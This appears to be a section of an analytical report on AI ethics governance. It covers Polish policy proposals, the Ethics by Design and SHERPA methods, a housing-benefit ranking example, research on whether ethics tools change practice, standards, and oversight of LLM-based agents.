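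Employees are often best placed to tell whether a company follows its stated values, provided they can speak freely. Biddle and colleagues cite an open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. Such agreements make a company's claims about its values harder to believe, though they do not prove those values false.

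Procedures are weaker evidence. In her chapter of the 2025 report, Iwona Karkliniewska recommends that programmers, ethicists, lawyers and managers analyse risks together, and that the results go into the organisation's management reports. An auditor can check whether this happens, but people can hold the meetings and file the reports as mechanically as they tick boxes.

Even costly decisions do not prove that an organisation has internalised ethical principles, because a bank that fears fines may behave just like one that cares about its applicants. The difference shows mainly where there is no legal requirement or the law has not yet taken effect. A bank that already explains its loan decisions more fully than current law requires gives better evidence of its commitment than one that waits for the AI Act's postponed rules.

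A harder case would be a law that required something unethical. *Kodeksy etyczne i standardy etyczne dotyczące sztucznej inteligencji* gives the example of a state that orders the surveillance of innocent citizens, and criticises the Guidelines for not stating firmly that morality can require people to disobey the law. An engineer who had internalised respect for autonomy would have good reason to refuse the order, but could not then meet the requirement that trustworthy AI be lawful.

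### Teaching ethics as a skill

Chojnowski wants people to start acquiring these values before they join an organisation. In the lecture, he argued that universities should teach the ethics of technology to students, lecturers and researchers in law, management and the sciences that use AI, as well as in philosophy and computer science. He describes ethical virtues as skills that people can practise. The aim is for future programmers to notice an ethical problem while designing a system, see whose interests conflict and find a solution, instead of treating ethics as formal compliance.

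He thinks a course fails if it offers only one part of this. Theory alone is too abstract, and relying only on codes makes ethics superficial and formalistic. Moral sensitivity without theory or codes amounts to ignorance, while students who can recognise problems but not solve them in their own work are incompetent. Technical skill without commitment reduces ethics to procedure.

His model is Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard programme that the computer scientist Barbara Grosz helped to create. Harvard places ethics modules throughout its computer science curriculum instead of offering a separate ethics course, so students meet the subject repeatedly. A class on machine learning might examine how a loan model trained on past decisions repeats the bias in them. Grosz says students can learn to ask whether they should build a technology as well as whether they can.

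Chojnowski expects obstacles, including staff shortages, a lack of institutional support and grades that do not reflect ethical work. He gives no evidence that graduates of such courses build better systems. The approach does address Mittelstadt's point about missing professional norms, since shared training is one way a profession acquires them. But a programmer who spots an unfair loan model still needs a manager willing to change it.

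### Sroka's recommendations to central government

In the closing chapter of the report by Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji, Sroka argues that public bodies should set an example and also require ethical AI from their private partners. His main proposal is a Central AI Ethics Council for national and local government and public institutions, based at a ministry or at the Chancellery of the Prime Minister.

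The council would write common standards for introducing AI, advise on systems before and after they are introduced, and monitor their social effects. It would also train and certify officials, consult the public, publish regular reports and set up a procedure for reporting and investigating abuses. Sroka also wants a list of the most important state institutions whose use of AI affects society, such as the social insurance institution, the national health fund, the police and the courts. An independent panel of experts would assess their systems at the start and then periodically.

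Like Google's council, this one would only advise, which is a weakness. The police could receive a critical opinion on a crime prediction system and keep using it. But public reports would make it embarrassing to ignore the council, and investigating complaints would give it information that Google's council never had. It would be stronger if public bodies had to explain in writing why they rejected its advice.

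Sroka's proposal on public money has more force. He wants the rules for state aid and grants to include ethical criteria, applied both when officials assess an application and while the project is running. A company that neglected ethics could then lose funding. He also recommends a public education campaign, scholarships for research on AI ethics, and grants for research centres and think tanks that work on ethical AI. He has an interest in the last recommendation because he sits on the council of one such think tank, the Centre for Technology Ethics.

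The working group only advises the ministry, so the government does not have to act on any of this. Two Polish initiatives overlap with Sroka's list but do not implement it. The first is a draft AI law that provides for a commission on the development and safety of AI, as Bańka mentioned in an interview for Radio Kraków. Such a commission would not replace a council that advises public bodies on the ethics of their own systems. The second is Warsaw's ethical framework for generative AI in public administration, which Michał Kuszewski discusses in an article in Polskie Towarzystwo Informatyczne's *Domena* (2026). Sroka wanted uniform standards for all institutions so that each city would not have to write its own.

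## Tools for organisations that build AI and for those that use it

Chojnowski recommends two closely related methods, Ethics by Design for developers and the SHERPA guidelines for users. Ethics by Design comes from SIENNA, another EU research project, and Chojnowski says the same researchers led both projects. He calls the approach for users "Ethically aligned Implementation", a name the SHERPA document does not use. SHERPA also produced guidelines for developers, as Lundgren, Brey and colleagues (2019) explain in *D3.2 Guidelines for the development and the use of SIS* (smart information systems).

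### Ethics by Design

In her chapter of the report by Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji, Anna Kowalska describes Ethics by Design as a way to make ethics an ordinary requirement of a system, just like reliability and safety. She thinks adding ethics at the end works badly for AI, because many ethical problems come from the data and modelling methods, which a team chooses early.

Dainow and Brey (2021) give a longer version of the method in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote the document at the European Commission's request, mainly for EU-funded researchers, but following it is voluntary and it is not official EU guidance.

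The method starts from six values: human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, accountability and oversight, and transparency. These largely match the Guidelines' seven requirements. Technical robustness and safety is not on the list, probably because engineers already treat it as part of their job.

Five levels lead from a value to everyday work:

| Level | What it contains | Example: fairness |
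| --- | --- | --- |
| Values | The ethical aims | Fairness |
| Conditions | What the system must be like | The system shows no racial bias |
| Guidelines | What developers must do, and when | Test the data for bias while collecting them, and correct any bias before using them |
| Methodologies | The team's own way of organising its work | Add the test to the matching step of the team's usual process |
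| Tools and methods | Specific aids | Datasheets for Datasets, a standard way to document where data came from and what they contain |

Fairness turns into a task at the level of guidelines. Ethics by Design then assigns such tasks to six stages of a project, which may overlap or repeat. For fairness they run roughly like this:

1. Specifying objectives. The team considers whether the system could discriminate or leave some people worse off, and changes the objectives if so. If the aim itself conflicts with the values, the project stops.
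2. Specifying requirements. Fairness goes into the technical specification, and the team assesses the ethical risks of its plan.
3. High-level design. The team plans how to select data and check them for bias. It also has to justify any feature that would serve some users better than others.
4. Collecting and preparing data. Dainow and Brey advise teams to assume that data are biased until they have shown otherwise. Developers check, for example, that they have not deleted a minority while cleaning the data.
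5. Detailed design and development. Programmers look for bias in the algorithm itself. They can use counterfactual tests, in which they change one characteristic of a person and see whether the result changes.
6. Testing and evaluation. The team treats an ethical failure as seriously as a software bug. A system that works but fails its ethical requirements is not finished.

How much a team has to do depends on what the system is for. In Dainow and Brey's example, software that approves personal loans must be able to explain each decision, while software that manages appointments needs less transparency.

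They also want organisations to name the people responsible for ethics and give them the authority to enforce their decisions, which Google's council never had. In a small firm, this could be a part-time role for a senior developer. A large one might need a department, with people on the board and in the programming teams.

Kowalska's main reservation is that the method is still too general. To adapt it to a particular project, ethicists have to work with data engineers, system architects and everyone else involved, and many teams have no ethicist. She proposes separate guidance for projects that work with images, text and tables, with examples of suitable tools. Dainow and Brey's document also suggests tailoring the advice to different types of data, in what looks like an editorial comment left in by mistake.

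### The SHERPA guidelines

The guidelines for users have a more complicated structure, and Chojnowski devotes his second chapter to explaining it. Brey, Lundgren and colleagues, in *Guidelines for the Ethical Use of AI and Big Data Systems*, start from COBIT and ITIL, two widely used models for managing information technology. In the combined model, the board of directors is responsible for the organisation's IT strategy. Executive managers are responsible for five stages:

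1. planning how to manage IT
2. buying or designing a system
3. introducing it
4. running it
5. monitoring and improving it

Brey and colleagues then add seven high-level requirements, which they took from the Guidelines with small changes. For example, they moved human oversight from the first requirement to accountability. Each requirement has several sub-requirements. Those for fairness are to avoid unfair bias, prevent discrimination and include the people with a stake in the system.

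Chojnowski points out that even the sub-requirements are too general to put into practice. The actual instructions are in a numbered list of 72 further requirements, which he calls "final". Requirements 1 to 9 are the general guidelines, which follow the management model. Under requirement 1, for instance, the organisation appoints "ethics leaders" at every level, and the one on the board is responsible for the ethical practice of the whole organisation. The rest are the operational guidelines, which Brey and colleagues group by high-level requirement and sub-requirement, usually stating the stages at which each applies.

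Chojnowski counts nine general and 62 operational requirements, which makes 71, but gives the total as 72. The total is correct, because the original has 63 operational requirements, numbered 10 to 72 (with 45 split into 45a and 45b). He also gives the wrong stages for a few requirements. For example, he applies requirement 10, on autonomy, to all five stages, but the original does not apply it to the running of the system.

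The original also has inconsistencies. For example, its overview table shows no work on bias at the planning stage, although several bias requirements apply there. Anyone who uses the guidelines should rely on the text of each requirement rather than the table.

Chojnowski criticises the terminology because readers have to distinguish three kinds of "requirement", but he considers this a problem of presentation that does not make the approach less sensible or useful. He also admits that matching the final requirements to project stages takes more work than in Ethics by Design. He thinks the extra work may be worth it because it makes an organisation more likely to think the process through and fit it to its own needs.

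This defence is consistent with his warning against formal compliance, but he gives no example of an organisation that has benefited in this way. A small office without an ethics officer might give up. Some of the effort also goes into working out what the document means, which doesn't make anyone think harder about ethics.

Chojnowski analyses only the structure of the guidelines and deliberately leaves out the content of the final requirements. His chapter shows a manager where to find the rules on bias, but not what to ask of a supplier. The guidelines themselves are not a complete set of instructions either. Brey and colleagues consider them ready for managers and ethics officers, but say that the staff who operate the systems may first need training and clearly assigned roles.

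### An illustration: ranking benefit applications

Suppose a public office buys a system that ranks housing benefit applications by urgency, and caseworkers deal with the highest-ranked ones first. The supplier trains the model on past decisions, from a time when officials often put incomplete forms aside. Many of those forms came from people who spoke little Polish, so the model could learn to rank such people low, however badly they need housing.

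Under Ethics by Design, the supplier starts by considering who could lose from the ranking, and consults them or their representatives. It writes into the specification that people in equal need should get a similar rank, whatever their origin. While preparing the data, it avoids simply deleting the incomplete forms, since this would remove many of the people at risk. It looks for a better measure of urgency than the officials' old decisions, and documents the change.

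Programmers then change the nationality on test applications and compare the ranks. This counterfactual test could miss the problem, because the model may be reacting to the incomplete form rather than to nationality. So the supplier also needs to compare the ranks of whole groups with similar needs. If it finds a gap, it keeps working on the system.

Under the SHERPA guidelines, the office starts before the purchase by checking the system's purpose against its ethics guidelines and including ethical criteria in its requirements (requirement 5). If it orders a custom-built system, it should prefer a developer who uses a method such as Ethics by Design (5b). If it buys a ready-made one, it compares several vendors, preferably by testing their products (5c). It also has to find out whether the data represent its own applicants and demand enough information from the supplier to judge the system's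 bias (45a).

Once the system is in use, the office needs a procedure for avoiding bias in the data its staff enter (45b) and a way for people to report unfair results (46). It also trains caseworkers not to rely too much on the ranking (49). If a manager later suggests treating a low rank as a sign of fraud, the office has to consider how that new use would affect applicants (47).

The office cannot leave all this to the supplier. Dainow and Brey hold an organisation responsible for the ethical state of any AI system it uses, even if someone else built it. There is also a practical reason, since a model that works fairly in Warsaw may give wrong results for applicants in a rural district. The caseworkers can also cause unfairness that no test of the model would reveal, for example by never reaching the bottom of the list.

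Neither method sets a maximum acceptable gap between groups. The office should set one before it sees the test results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever gap the system produces.

### Do ethics tools change practice?

The 2025 report approaches this question through an older study, *Putting AI ethics to work*, for which Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman collected 169 documents on AI ethics between May 2019 and December 2020. They excluded the many that only stated or discussed principles, along with other unsuitable documents, which left 39 practical tools. They compared these tools with established practices such as environmental impact assessment and financial audit.

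Marzena Tyl presents their findings in her chapter of the report by Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji. The three kinds of tools were impact assessments, audits, and technical or design tools. They were so numerous and varied that both developers and buyers had trouble choosing. None was based on specific legislation, so using them was voluntary self-regulation. In other fields, impact assessments and audits follow national and international rules, and outsiders verify them. The tools also did little to include people who neither make AI systems nor decide about them, such as the applicants in the housing example.

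Tyl notes that the study needs updating because it dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Ayling and Chapman also analysed only the documents, not what happened when organisations used the tools, and updating the study would not fix that limitation.

Research on that question was discouraging for a long time. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) cites a survey in which AI practitioners said that ethics guidelines had very little effect on their behaviour, and another study that found the usability of most tools severely limited. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* attributes the limited effect of most toolkits to a reductionist idea of ethics. Ethics by Design is open to this criticism because it breaks fairness down into tasks. However, without such a breakdown, developers could not apply the Guidelines directly.

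*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review, is more encouraging. It covers 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Up to 2022, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness, and those who did usually improvised. Studies published since 2023 describe established testing procedures, specialised jobs and, in some companies, performance targets that include documentation. One study found that fairness testing had become habitual for some developers, especially where their employer supported learning and the use of toolkits.

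Deng and colleagues also found that the tools are still poorly adapted to particular products, industries and ways of working, much as Kowalska complained. Training is limited, and support from employers is uneven.

Their review supplies some of the evidence Chojnowski lacked for his warning about formal compliance. A few studies covered fields such as finance, recruitment and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Organisations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or staff with the right expertise. Some practitioners elsewhere worried that documentation could become a compliance exercise.

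This evidence shows that companies have changed how they work, but it provides much less information about whether their systems have become fairer. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The review left out studies that dealt only with public-sector developers, so it is weak evidence about a benefits office.

There is even less evidence on the SHERPA guidelines. SHERPA held 35 interviews with stakeholders across Europe, 14 of them about the project's recommendations, including the guidelines. Such interviews can show whether people find the guidelines sensible, but not whether an office that follows them treats applicants more fairly.

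### Technical standards

Standards can provide the outside verification that Ayling and Chapman found missing. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to control its use or development of AI. The standard covers many of the same topics as SHERPA's general guidelines, but an independent body can certify that an organisation meets it.

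The certificate covers how the organisation is managed, not each of its products, so a supplier could hold one and still sell a system that ranks some applicants unfairly. The standard and the ethics tools therefore work best together, because the standard requires a supplier to assign and review the work, and Ethics by Design gives the supplier's developers specific things to check.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing another set of standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it can presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This would link tools and law more closely, as Tyl wants. But these standards are late, so for now organisations must rely largely on voluntary tools.

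Brey and colleagues refer readers to forthcoming standards on algorithmic bias, which they expected to give more precise procedures than they could offer. Under their requirement 28, an organisation should not deploy a system unless it follows suitable standards or widely adopted protocols for managing data.

### General-purpose models and agents

Both methods are older than ChatGPT and work best when a team builds or buys a system for a known purpose. The developer of a large language model cannot specify objectives in this way, because customers will use the model for purposes the developer has not thought of. A company that builds a benefits assistant on such a model does know the purpose, so it can still consult applicants, set conditions and test the results. But it usually cannot inspect the model's training data, so it has to depend more on testing.

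The SHERPA guidelines adapt somewhat better because they are meant for organisations that often did not build the system. But under requirement 45a, someone should analyse the training data for bias before the purchase, and few public offices could persuade a large AI company to allow this. Requirement 38 is more realistic because the office only has to ask the supplier about the data "whenever possible". Suppliers also update their models often, and Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to keep documentation current when models change quickly. An office should repeat its own bias tests whenever the underlying model changes.

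Agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, are a harder case. Suppose the housing system also writes to applicants for missing documents and closes the application if they do not reply. Requirement 72 includes a human in the loop, but caseworkers cannot review every step if the agent takes thousands a day. The office would have to decide which actions need a person's approval, and these should clearly include closing an application.

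In a short section on systems that make decisions, Brey and colleagues say organisations should set clear procedures for what a fully autonomous system can and cannot do, and test it properly. This is a starting point, but they do not explain how to divide an agent's work into steps that need approval and steps that do not. The office would also have to check more than the ranking for bias, since an applicant who could not understand the agent's letter might lose the benefit even if the ranking was fair.
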